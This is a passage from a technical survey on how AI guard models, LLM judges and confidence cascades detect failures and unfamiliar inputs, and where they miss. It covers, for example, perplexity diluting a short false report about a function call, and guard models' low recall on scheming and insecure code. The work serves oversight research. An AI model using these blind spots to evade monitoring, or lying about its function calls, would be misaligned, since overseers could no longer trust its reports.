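Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a short anomaly has little effect on it. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens with an average surprise (−log p) of 2. Its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If ten tokens in a false report about a function call have a surprise of 8 instead, the average rises to 2.12 and the perplexity rises to 8.3, a value that could easily be within the normal range. If the conversation instead contains 100 flattering tokens with a surprise of 5, the perplexity rises to 13.5. This fits the benchmark results, in which perplexity helped detect sycophancy but not deception about function calls.

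Averaging activations also loses information. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which each familiar text has two tokens, with activations near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts would pass. In the summarisation test, 27.8% of unfamiliar inputs also passed with the best earlier method, compared with 4.7% with AP-OOD. In English-to-French translation, the share fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. The unfamiliar texts in these tests came from other sources and subjects, so the results do not show whether AP-OOD would detect a lie about a function call.

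Feng and colleagues got their best Mahalanobis results from the activations at the last token, where the guard model makes its decision. Average recall was 44.8% with those activations, 39.3% with an average over all tokens, and 39.4% with the last token's activations in the original Gemma model, before it was trained as a guard. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made models worse at recognising unfamiliar subjects, because it broke up the clusters that texts on the same subject form. The two results are compatible if training a guard model makes the features related to safety more distinct and other features less distinct.

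That trade-off may also explain some of the misses. When Feng and colleagues plotted a Qwen guard model's activations, familiar conversations fell mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. The activations for sycophantic and controlling answers were close to this line, so Mahalanobis distance added little for them. Function calls and insecure code were further from the line, and their recall rose the most in relative terms, but it started near zero.

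The ensemble used the highest score from five guard models. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of some safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise too. The ensemble therefore helps only if the models differ more on unfamiliar conversations than on familiar ones. Their outputs were highly correlated, and the ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model.

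### More varied training data

Developers could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it learns to recognise kinds it hasn't seen. Feng and colleagues tried this by training guard models on six of the seven failures and testing each model on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the left-out failure was about 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model and 39% for the original with both detectors.

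Some of that improvement comes from similarity between the test sets. Two of them involve deception about function calls, so training a guard model on one makes the other less unfamiliar. Without those two sets, the original guard model averages 43%, and varied training averages 58%, only slightly ahead of the 54% with both detectors.

To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, the researchers also trained six guard models on one extra failure each and counted how many conversations at least one of them caught. A single model trained on all six extra failures caught many more conversations with scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden function calls (41% against 24%). It caught fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%), and the other results differed by less than three percentage points. The researchers conclude that variety helps with some failures but is not reliable enough on its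 own. The comparison somewhat favors the six models, because each has a 1% false alarm rate and together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

Even after the varied training, recall on insecure code was only 1.9%. The other six failures seem to contain little information about what makes code unsafe, and an operator who had never thought of that risk would have no reason to add examples of insecure code.

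### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard model alone flagged none of Feng and colleagues' 500 harmless Swahili conversations. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. If 200 of a service's 10,000 daily outputs were harmless and in Swahili, the combination with Mahalanobis distance would send about 197 of them to experts every day.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector then reduced the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall on the benchmark stayed at 44.8%. The formula helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose that 2,000 familiar cases have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and that Swahili conversations are 30 units away. Adding 20 of them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 10, so their Mahalanobis distance falls from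 30 to about 9.5.

Whether the repair would work for another unfamiliar group depends on where that group's activations lie. If another African language differed from English in roughly the same direction as Swahili, the 20 Swahili conversations might cover it too. Legal contracts or medical records would probably differ in other directions, and the operator would need new examples for each. The study did not test a second group. Reading 20 conversations is little work for one large group, but fifty small groups would require reading a thousand, and someone would have to notice each group first.

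The repair might also hide real failures. The detector now treats Swahili as normal, but none of the benchmark's seven failures is in Swahili, so the unchanged recall does not show whether the monitor would catch a harmful Swahili conversation. The guard model's perfect record on harmless Swahili is not reassuring either, because a model that could not understand Swahili might also flag nothing.

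### Limits in principle

A detector's accepted region is the set of cases that score below its threshold. If a new kind of case falls entirely inside this region, the detector will miss it, however much familiar data the developers used. A detector can therefore detect only certain kinds of unfamiliar cases, and theorists have tried to work out which.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone. They identify a condition that any learnable problem must meet and prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. If some inputs look identical whether they come from a familiar source or a new one, for example, the best decision about them depends on how many come from the new source, which familiar data cannot show. Fang and colleagues add that the conditions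 behind some of their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that works for every problem in a class. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the required size vary with the problem. This gives operators a weaker guarantee, because the number of examples they need may depend on facts about the unfamiliar cases that nobody knows yet.

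Likelihood estimates can also fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues use a common definition, under which a case x is OOD if its probability under the familiar distribution, p(x), is below some small threshold. A detector based on this definition would train a generative model to estimate p(x) and flag cases with low values. But image models trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that training with artificial outliers, a common remedy, also fails on some datasets.

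The most probable case can be an atypical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But so many sequences have around ten tails that nearly every real run will be one of these typical sequences, and 100 heads in a row would be good reason to suspect a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that detectors check whether a case belongs to the typical set instead of whether its likelihood is high. For text, such a test would flag unusually low as well as unusually high perplexity, so it might catch a model that keeps repeating a stock sentence. The test succeeded in many of the cases where likelihood had failed, but its results on the same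 pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another.

Density is also a problematic measure of unfamiliarity when the data are continuous, as embeddings are, because it depends on how each feature is scaled. If a developer stretches part of a feature's scale, the density there falls even though the cases haven't changed. An embedding model involves many such choices of scale, so a text can be in a low-density region under one model but not another, even with perfect density estimates for both.

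Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. Detectors based on uncertainty find inputs near the boundary between known classes, while those based on features find inputs that are far from the training data in the model's own representation. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution. Their cat-and-dog classifier, for example, confidently labelled an airplane as one of the two animals. If a classifier gives an airplane the same features as a cat, no threshold on those features can separate them. They find that larger models, more data, combining the two approaches and training with example outliers do not remove this mismatch, and that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

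MOOD is consistent with this criticism, since the detectors missed almost all the insecure code. It also shows that a detector can be useful even if it measures the wrong thing, because both detectors added recall on jailbreaks and scheming without any examples of either.

### Two encouraging results

Ganguly and colleagues report much better detection than MOOD would suggest. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. It converts each text into three embeddings and draws a ball around each safe example, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest safe neighbour. Two measures record whether a new text falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. Two others draw a ball around the new text using the other texts in the test batch, so a text's score depends partly on the rest of its batch. Checking text every 20 tokens during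 generation added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

When set to catch 95% of harmful texts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts on OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, and 3.5% on another set, Davidson. DuoGuard, the guard model that the paper mainly compares with T3, wrongly flagged 75% and 62%. Perspective API, a commercial service, did better than DuoGuard, at 52% and 11%, and slightly outperformed T3 on a third set, Civil Comments.

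The larger problem is that Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from each benchmark but the safe ones from their own collection of instructions and questions. A detector could therefore do well by telling social media posts from instructions, whether or not the posts were offensive. The same problem affects the tests in more than 14 languages, where T3's AUROC was consistently high. The detector had learned from English text, so it could flag a harmful Japanese text because of its language rather than its content. The researchers do not appear to have included harmless Japanese texts, which would have served the same purpose as Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations.

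Other results suggest that this matters. On OR-Bench, which tests safe prompts that look dangerous, the two versions of T3 had to flag 22% and 25% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 had to flag 15%. On XSTest, a set of plainly worded prompts, T3's AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred answers in HH-RLHF as safe examples and the rejected answers as harmful ones, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. The paired answers were very similar, and the preferred ones contained a lot of toxic text. T3 did detect attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. It can evidently detect some subtle differences in wording, but a true report of a function call and a false one may differ by a single word.

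Liu and colleagues apply OOD methods to a different problem, which is predicting whether a language model's answer is wrong. Their better method measures, at each token, how far the model's final activations would have to move before another token became the most probable one. If wᵢ is the output layer's weight vector for token i and bᵢ its bias, the distance from the current choice a to an alternative c is approximately

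|(wₐ − w_c) · z + (bₐ − b_c)| ÷ ‖wₐ − w_c‖

The method divides this by the distance between z and an average of the training activations, then averages over the alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A small result means the model was close to writing something else. The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 across two models and three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. This advantage can disappear when answers are only a few words long. The method added about 2% to the running time.

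This score measures uncertainty, so Li and colleagues' criticism would apply if an operator used it to find unfamiliar inputs. For triage, however, unfamiliarity matters mainly because it may lead to wrong verdicts. A direct predictor of errors would be more useful, since a confident, correct answer to an unfamiliar question would not need an expert. But the researchers chose the number of alternative tokens using training questions from each benchmark and tested the score on questions from the same source, so their results do not show whether it still predicts errors on new kinds of questions. Even on familiar questions, a score with an AUROC of 0.69 would leave many errors undetected.

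### Familiar to which system?

All of these methods compare a case with reference data. For a small image classifier, the obvious reference is its training set. A large language model's training data are often secret and, even when public, too large to process. Liu and colleagues faced this problem because their formulas require an average over the training activations. They replaced that average with the point at which the output layer gives every token equal probability, which is zero for Llama 3.2 3B. In one test of their simpler method, this substitute gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for an average computed from the benchmark's own training questions.

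Even a complete list of the training data might not show whether a failure is unfamiliar to a monitor. The internet contains plenty of insecure code and flattery, so the models behind Feng and colleagues' monitors had probably seen both. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training, and that the failures that matter are those missing from this stage. Their results support this, since familiarity with insecure code did not help the guard models flag it. But commercial guard models have had far more of this later training than those in MOOD, so the benchmark's recall figures are not estimates of how well those products work.

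An operator deciding whether to accept a verdict can use the calibration set as a reference, since it is available and small enough to work with. A strong judge may be familiar with Swahili, but if the calibration set contains no Swahili, the operator has no measured error rate for it. If the set includes many cases that are unfamiliar to the judge, the measured error rate already reflects the judge's difficulty with them. The operator can embed the calibration cases with any suitable model, without access to the judge's training data.

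However, the two uses of reference data require different amounts. Twenty harmless examples were enough to stop the Mahalanobis detector from flagging most Swahili conversations. Certifying that the judge's error rate on Swahili is below 10% would take at least 22 error-free verdicts, the same minimum as for any separate group. An operator who updates the detector first would stop sending most Swahili conversations to experts before having enough labels to know how often the judge is wrong about them.

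## Experiments with cascades that accept, abstain or escalate

Several recent cascades build on a design that Jung and colleagues published in 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025. Their judges predict which of two answers to a question most people would prefer. The cascade gives no verdict on a pair if every tier's confidence falls below its threshold. The sequential test described earlier sets these thresholds, and a poor measure of confidence leaves more cases for people to judge.

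The obvious measure is the probability that the judge gives to its own choice. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers replaced this measure with a method called Simulated Annotators. The prompt shows the judge five earlier pairs with the choices one person made, and asks it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. Repeating this with examples from N different people (usually five) gives N sets of probabilities, and the judge's confidence is the highest average:

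confidence = max over y of (1/N) × Σⱼ p(y | new pair, examples from person j)

If four simulated people prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the fifth gives it only 0.2, the confidence is 0.76, although most of the individual prompts would have returned 0.9.

The average gap fell from 22 points to 9.5 when the examples contained people's real choices, and to 11.3 when the researchers replaced those choices with coin flips, so most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts. Imitating real people made more difference on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, where the gap was 7.9 points with coin flips and 3.9 with real choices.

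The main cascade ran from Mistral 7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo and was calibrated on 500 labelled pairs. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, it covered 55.7% of pairs, so people would have to judge the other 44%. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it covered 63.2% with a target of 85%, which would leave 37% for people. GPT-4 alone, accepting any verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85, covered 95% of ChatArena but met the target in only one of 1,000 runs.

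Using five simulated people also multiplies the number of model calls, so on ChatArena the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about each pair. With one simulated person, it cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. Adding the other four saved 23 human judgments per thousand pairs, which is worthwhile only if human judgments are expensive.

Human annotators also disagreed more on the pairs that the cascade left for people. Three to five annotators judged each of 600 ChatArena pairs, and the share who sided with the majority averaged 0.902 on pairs that the cascade settled and 0.815 on pairs that it did not. Coin flips would give between 0.69 and 0.75 with so few annotators, so 0.815 reflects a good deal of disagreement. One person's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on an escalated pair than on a pair the cascade settled.

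To test the cascade under distribution shift, the researchers calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and ran it on answers from others. It still met the 85% target in 91% of runs, but coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. They divided the chatbots at random, so the second group was not systematically newer or stronger, unlike the new chatbots in Singh and colleagues' experiments. This is good evidence that a cascade can cope with new chatbots about as strong as those it was calibrated on.

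### More candidates and more evidence

A judge that picks the best of twenty answers spreads its probability over all of them. If the top answer gets 0.30, the other nineteen might get about 0.04 each, or the runner-up might get 0.28. A threshold on the highest probability leads to the same decision in both cases, even though the first has a clear winner and the second is nearly a tie.

The Localize-Then-Decide method from Li and colleagues splits the choice into two steps. For each calibration case, it records how highly the judge ranked the answer people preferred. The conformal method described earlier then turns those ranks into a cut-off. If the cut-off for a 90% target is three, the judge keeps its top three answers for every new case, and this shortlist should contain the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. In the second step, the judge compares the top two answers on the shortlist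 and gives a verdict only if the margin between them passes a calibrated threshold. If this step is also right 90% of the time, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The 90% for the shortlist is an average over all cases, so the shortlists that miss the right answer could be concentrated among the cases that pass the margin test. The combined guarantee therefore also assumes that a larger margin does not make a missing answer more likely. Li and colleagues' measurements support this assumption on their four datasets, but an operator would have to check it again after a shift.

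With ten candidate summaries and an 81% agreement target, the two-step method raised the coverage of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 56% to 70%. A cascade of three Qwen models reached 78%, compared with 64% for the largest of them alone. The paper also reports that GPT-OSS met the target in 97% of runs with two steps and 76% with one. The 76% figure is hard to reconcile with the same table, where one-step agreement has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Even allowing for rounding, no distribution with that mean and spread could fall below 81% in more than about one run in six, but a 76% success rate means missing the target in about one in four. The gain in coverage is therefore better supported than the claim that one step breaks the guarantee.

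A judge may also be unsure because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes a system that searches for the missing fact before abstaining. The judge first grades an answer to a trivia question from memory. If its uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge grade the answer again. If uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the judge abstains. With a 20% ceiling on errors, searching raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on one of the harder question sets from 7% to 82%, and Llama 3.1 8B's coverage on another from 40% to 85%.

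Those figures are for answers by a fairly small model. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, no judge covered more than 53% of either hard set. With a 5% ceiling, coverage never exceeded 21% on any set for either model's answers. Searching also made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second step needs its own threshold.

The average error rate stayed at or below the ceiling in all 32 combinations of judge, dataset and answering model. However, a small language model produced the "correct" marks by comparing answers with a reference, and nobody reviewed the cases on which the judge abstained. The proof also covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main results use the best of many pairs. (The paper reports a stricter variant that corrects for this search.)

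About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for two of the question sets. Most of the top results had moved or disappeared, but with the old thresholds, error rates stayed below their ceilings and coverage changed by at most six points. This is reassuring about changes in the evidence, but the experiment did not test new kinds of question.

### Errors that the tiers share

Searching gives the judge new information, but a stronger judge often has to work from the same text as the weaker one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the two make different mistakes. They compared Jev and a similar cheap judge, Perplexity's Decider, with fast LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The comparison covered 5,003 judgments, each on a single criterion, such as whether a chatbot's medical reply contained a required warning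 or how well a learner's essay was organised.

On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. These results agree with the earlier comparison of Jev and GPT-6.

Compared with sending every case to the stronger tier, a two-tier cascade changes only the verdicts on cases that the first tier keeps. Its gain in accuracy is therefore

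P(kept, first tier right, second wrong) − P(kept, first tier wrong, second right)

If the tiers are usually wrong on the same items, both terms are small. Rao and Callison-Burch tuned the thresholds to the test labels, which no operator could do in practice, and the best cascade was still only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. With each company's more expensive model as the second tier, the largest gain was 1.7 points. The cost saving was much larger, since the fast LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the cheap ones.

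Some of the shared errors may be faults in the labels. On most of the graded criteria, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. For the essays, 47% of the labels fell halfway between two levels before the researchers rounded them up, so a judge that chose the lower level was wrong only because of the rounding. But if the labels represent what an operator wants, these disagreements are still errors in practice, and an expert would see the confident, shared ones only in an audit.

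### Ten shifted environments

The experiments above mostly used similar cases for calibration and testing. In a preprint from October 2026, Saeed and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of cases for each. Their system, SHIFT-JEV, uses small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The tasks don't involve evaluating AI output, but judging an output "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is also a choice from a fixed list.

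The researchers trained the models on four familiar tasks: sorting news by topic, recognising the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no reading questions and answering school science questions. They then tested them in ten shifted environments:

- three new subjects, namely bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, financial posts with 20 topics, and the general-knowledge test MMLU
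- two sets of news articles in which some topics had become much rarer
- one set of requests to a digital assistant, half of which matched none of the listed intents
- four sets of familiar questions with changed options, which the researchers reordered, reworded, supplemented with a near-duplicate, or stripped of the correct answer.

New subjects reduced performance the most. Before any further training, the accuracy of the larger model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 91% on familiar tasks to 55% on bank requests. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 73% to 18%, but its confidence stayed high.

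SHIFT-JEV decides when to abstain using a score from a logistic regression, which predicts whether the model is wrong from signals such as its highest probability, the margin over the second-highest, and the number of options. The researchers fitted the regression on familiar tasks plus two unrelated ones, which stood in for future shifts, and certified the thresholds on separate cases. The table shows results for a 10% ceiling on errors. Each method had 27 tests, one for each combination of nine environments and three training runs. These exclude the environment without a correct answer.

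| Measure of confidence | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: tests over 10% | 4B: coverage | 4B: tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43.4% | 15 | 55.5% | 5 |
| Conformal sets with a single label | 53.6% | 14 | 73.8% | 9 |
| Learned score, uncertainty signals only | 37.9% | 5 | 55.8% | 3 |
| Full system, with routing by distance | 33.3% | 4 | 60.1% | 6 |
| Full system's score, stricter threshold for every case | 32.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 2 |

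The learned score exceeded the ceiling in 3 to 5 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for the highest probability. It was hardly any better at ranking errors within an environment. Its advantage is probably that one threshold works across several tasks, since a probability of 0.6 means something different with 2 options than with 77. Conformal sets exceeded the ceiling in 9 to 14 tests, which is unsurprising because they guarantee a hit rate, not selective risk.

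These counts favour systems that abstain, because a system that answers nothing can't exceed the ceiling. With a 5% ceiling the full system had no failures, but its coverage under shift was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger. The 27 tests also share questions between training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 27 independent trials. The learned score's advantage depended on fine-tuning. On the original Qwen models, the full system could not certify a 10% ceiling, while using the highest probability as the score covered 24% of shifted cases with seven failures for the smaller model, and 53% with no failures for the larger.

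The full system also measures how far each input's embedding is from those of familiar inputs, and applies a stricter threshold when the distance is large. This changed little because unfamiliar inputs usually got the same threshold as familiar ones. The threshold for unfamiliar inputs is the lower of two limits on the risk score, one certified on familiar tasks and one on the stand-in tasks, and the second was rarely lower than the first. The distance also depends on the input text alone, so it stayed the same when only the options changed.

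An earlier version of the system included distance in the risk score, which raised the number of failures across three error ceilings from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Distance alone ranked errors at or near chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Bank requests were both distant and difficult, but some other distant inputs were easy, and the models confidently answered some familiar-looking general-knowledge questions wrong.

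No measure worked well when the correct answer was missing. Every response in these cases was wrong, but the full system abstained on only about 40% of them with either model. With the larger model, the abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

### Watching the whole stream

A single case may not look strange even when the mix of cases has changed. Stream-level detectors therefore combine evidence from many cases. CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total. In a common form, if zₜ is the standardised score of case t (such as its distance from familiar inputs) and k is a small allowance, the total is

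Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit. With k at 0.5, a shift that raises the average score from 0 to 2 adds about 1.5 per case, so S passes a limit of 8 within about six cases. If only 5% of cases shift by that amount, the average score rises by 0.1, which is less than the allowance, and S keeps falling back to zero.

Another detector counts the model's verdicts. It compares the number of times each label appears in a window of 50 cases, O, with the number expected from past data, E:

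χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E

Suppose four news topics used to be equally common, so that each should appear 12.5 times in a window of 50 items. If one now appears 35 times and the others 5 times each, χ² is 54. If the topic mix had not changed, χ² would exceed 7.8 in only about one window in twenty.

Saeed and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. They set the alarms so that about 5% of unshifted streams would trigger one. The table gives the share of fully shifted streams that each detector caught with the 4B model.

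| Detector | New subjects | Requests outside the list | Changed topic frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on highest probability | 97% | 94% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| CUSUM on embedding distance | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| CUSUM on learned risk score | 97% | 98% | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| χ² on predicted labels | 94% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

Only the label test detected changes in topic frequency. It caught 99% of these streams with the larger model and 95% with the smaller, after about 36 cases. The other detectors missed them because each article still looked like an ordinary news article and the model was as confident as before. The test needs no expert labels or extra computation, but its false alarm rate was above the target with both models.

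An operator could run the same test on the proportion of outputs that a check flags. This would detect a doubling of fraud, for example, if the check recognises enough of it. But in the opening example the label test would detect almost no change, because the check gave most of the new bad outputs the same verdict as good ones. The distance detector might find them if their text were unusual, but the smallest shift in these experiments replaced 25% of cases, five times the share in that example.

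### Responding to a shift

The table lists six responses to a detector's alarm, with one result for each. The results for web search and a stronger judge come from tests without a deliberate shift, so the effect of these two responses on new kinds of cases is less certain.

| Response | New expert labels | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | none | General-knowledge questions, 4B model | 66.5% coverage, 16.0% error | 59.3% coverage, 12.5% error |
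| Web search | none | Trivia answers, 20% error ceiling | 40% coverage | 85% coverage |
| Stronger judge | none | Grading against written criteria | best single judge | at most 2.7 points more accurate |
| New labels and a new threshold | 160 | Assistant requests, retrained 4B model | 0% coverage | 67.0% coverage, 3.5% error |
| Retraining with a test before release | about 400 | Bank requests, 0.6B model | 18.2% accuracy | 46.8% accuracy |
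| Suspending automation | none | Opening example, all outputs | 1,000 readings a day | 10,000 readings a day |

A stricter threshold can take effect immediately, but it works only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. On bank requests and financial posts, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's choices were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no useful threshold existed. On assistant requests, the smaller model's coverage was 14% with the simpler learned score and a fixed threshold. The full system's switch to a stricter threshold cut that coverage to under 5%, and the share of streams that exceeded the 10% ceiling rose from 20% to 38%. A stricter threshold can also be unnecessary. When topic frequencies changed, the smaller model's error rate was already 5.4%, but the full system still gave up more than 11 percentage points of coverage.

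The operator could instead always use the stricter of the two thresholds, without waiting for an alarm. This rule had the fewest failures with both models in the earlier table, but it lowered the larger model's coverage by 7.4 points compared with the full system. Saeed and colleagues found the rule only after analysing their results, so it needs testing on other shifts.

Searching for evidence should help when a new case involves facts the judge doesn't know, but it won't help when the operator's policy has changed, because the web doesn't contain the new policy's verdicts. For the false report about a failed function call, the useful evidence would be the function's actual result, which the operator could add to the prompt. A stronger judge given only the conversation might well repeat the weaker one's mistake.

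Expert labels let the operator measure the error rate on the new cases. After retraining the 4B model, Saeed and colleagues compared thresholds on the assistant requests. A threshold from the old tasks accepted none of them, while one certified on 160 new labels accepted 67% with a 3.5% error rate. But 160 labels were not always enough. The same procedure accepted 7% of financial posts, and 27% of those verdicts were wrong. With the smaller model, the error rate on the original tasks rose to 11.6%, above the ceiling.

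Unlike a new threshold, retraining can make the model more accurate. It can also make the model worse, so SHIFT-JEV tests every update on 80 new cases held out of training. The test ignores cases where the old and new versions are both right or both wrong. If the new version is right on 9 of the remaining cases and wrong on 3, a version no more accurate than the old one would do at least as well by chance about 7% of the time. This is below the 10% limit, so the update passes if accuracy on older tasks has not dropped by more than five points. If the new version is right on 11 and wrong on 5, the net gain is still six cases, but the probability rises to 10.5% and the system rejects the update.

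The gate rejected every update in a control stage with no shift. With the larger model, it also rejected an update for financial posts in all three training runs, even though the update gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the 80 cases. These rejections left the system's average accuracy at 79.9%, slightly below the 80.3% to 81.2% of simpler methods that always retrained. With the smaller model, the system did better than all of them, mostly because it mixed old examples into the new training data. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The amount of new data mattered more. The gate rejected the update with 75 labelled bank requests, but using 150 raised accuracy from 18% to 40%.

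A gate that checks only accuracy can approve a model whose old threshold no longer works. Saeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shihab, Akter and Sharma in which repeated fine-tuning caused conformal coverage (the hit rate, not the share of cases accepted) to collapse before accuracy did. In that study, recalibrating for each task fixed the problem, so every update needs fresh calibration labels as well as an accuracy test. For each new kind of case, SHIFT-JEV used 300 labels for training and 260 for these checks.

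Until those labels arrive, suspending automation is the only response that doesn't rely on unchecked verdicts. Suspending it only for the new cases would take far less of the experts' time, but it requires identifying those cases individually. The label test can show that the stream has changed, but not which cases are new.

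## How much expert work automated triage saves in routine use

In experiments, cascades have often settled more than half of all cases without a person. Companies that use triage daily seldom publish comparable figures, and some of the savings they report are in computing costs rather than expert time. Four deployments have enough published data to compare. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google screened image advertisements. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers code review at one software company, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) covers a system that approves low-risk code changes. The fourth deployment is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden summarised in *European Cancer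 Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Deployment | Cases | Share that people still saw | Measure of misses | Change in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 400 million images | not published | recall relative to an older model | not published |
| Software company | 196,212 code changes | 68%, down from 89% | reversed changes, later bug fixes | AI-written share rose from near zero to about 90% |
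| Meta | 535,290 code changes | not published; the system merged 62% of these | reversed changes, production incidents | more AI-written code, looser rules |
| MASAI | mammograms in a public screening programme | 100%, with 44% fewer readings | cancers found between screening rounds | no deliberate change |

### One verdict for many advertisements

Google wanted to enforce a policy that restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content, among other things. Running an LLM on every image would have taken too much computation, so Google used a pipeline that reduced 400 million images from 30 days of traffic to about 400,000. It has four steps:

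1. The pipeline selects images that might break the policy because they resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations, or get a high score from an older model.
2. It removes duplicates, inactive advertisements and images that already have labels, then groups similar images and picks representatives.
3. An LLM answers a question about each representative, such as whether it contains sexually suggestive content.
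4. The pipeline copies the answer to near-duplicates, and uses the new labels to select the next candidates.

Copying the answers doubled the number of advertisements labelled as violations.

Grouping saves the most when traffic is repetitive. Suppose 10,000 images form 100 groups of 100 near-duplicates. The LLM then has to judge only 100 images, one per group, which saves 99% of the work. If 500 of the 10,000 are new images with no near-duplicates, the other 9,500 form 95 groups, and the LLM has to judge 95 + 500 = 595 images. That is nearly six times as many, and the new images account for 84% of them, although they are only 5% of the traffic. An operator limited to 100 verdicts would have to leave most of the new images unjudged.

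Grouping also makes errors occur in batches. If the LLM is wrong about 5% of images, the expected number of wrong labels among the 10,000 repetitive images is 500, with or without grouping. Without grouping, the standard deviation is about 22 if the errors are independent. With groups of 100, it is about 218, because each wrong verdict applies to 100 images. The grouped figures also assume that all the images in a group should get the same verdict, which similar embeddings don't guarantee.

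The thousandfold reduction at Google came from filtering as well as grouping. The LLM judges only images that qualify in the first step, and Qiao and colleagues don't say how much of the reduction this step achieved. A new kind of violation from a new account might resemble nothing Google had labelled before, in which case the first step would exclude it unless the older model gave it a high score. New material could therefore reduce the share of traffic that the LLM judges just when more checking would be useful.

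The published results don't show how many violations the pipeline missed. Qiao and colleagues report twice the recall of the older model, with higher precision. A ratio of two recalls can be calculated without knowing the total number of violations, so the two recalls could be 80% and 40%, or 10% and 5%. To find out which, experts would have to review a sample of the images that the pipeline never selected. The pipeline helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image advertisements received under this policy.

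The saving is also in LLM verdicts, not expert readings. Qiao and colleagues say that human review time was scarce, but don't report how many advertisements people reviewed before or after the change. The policy experts' main documented task was to write and test the LLM's question, which they had to do only once per policy. Later that year, members of the same team turned to advertisers' content in a two-page paper, *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024).

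### Code review at one software company

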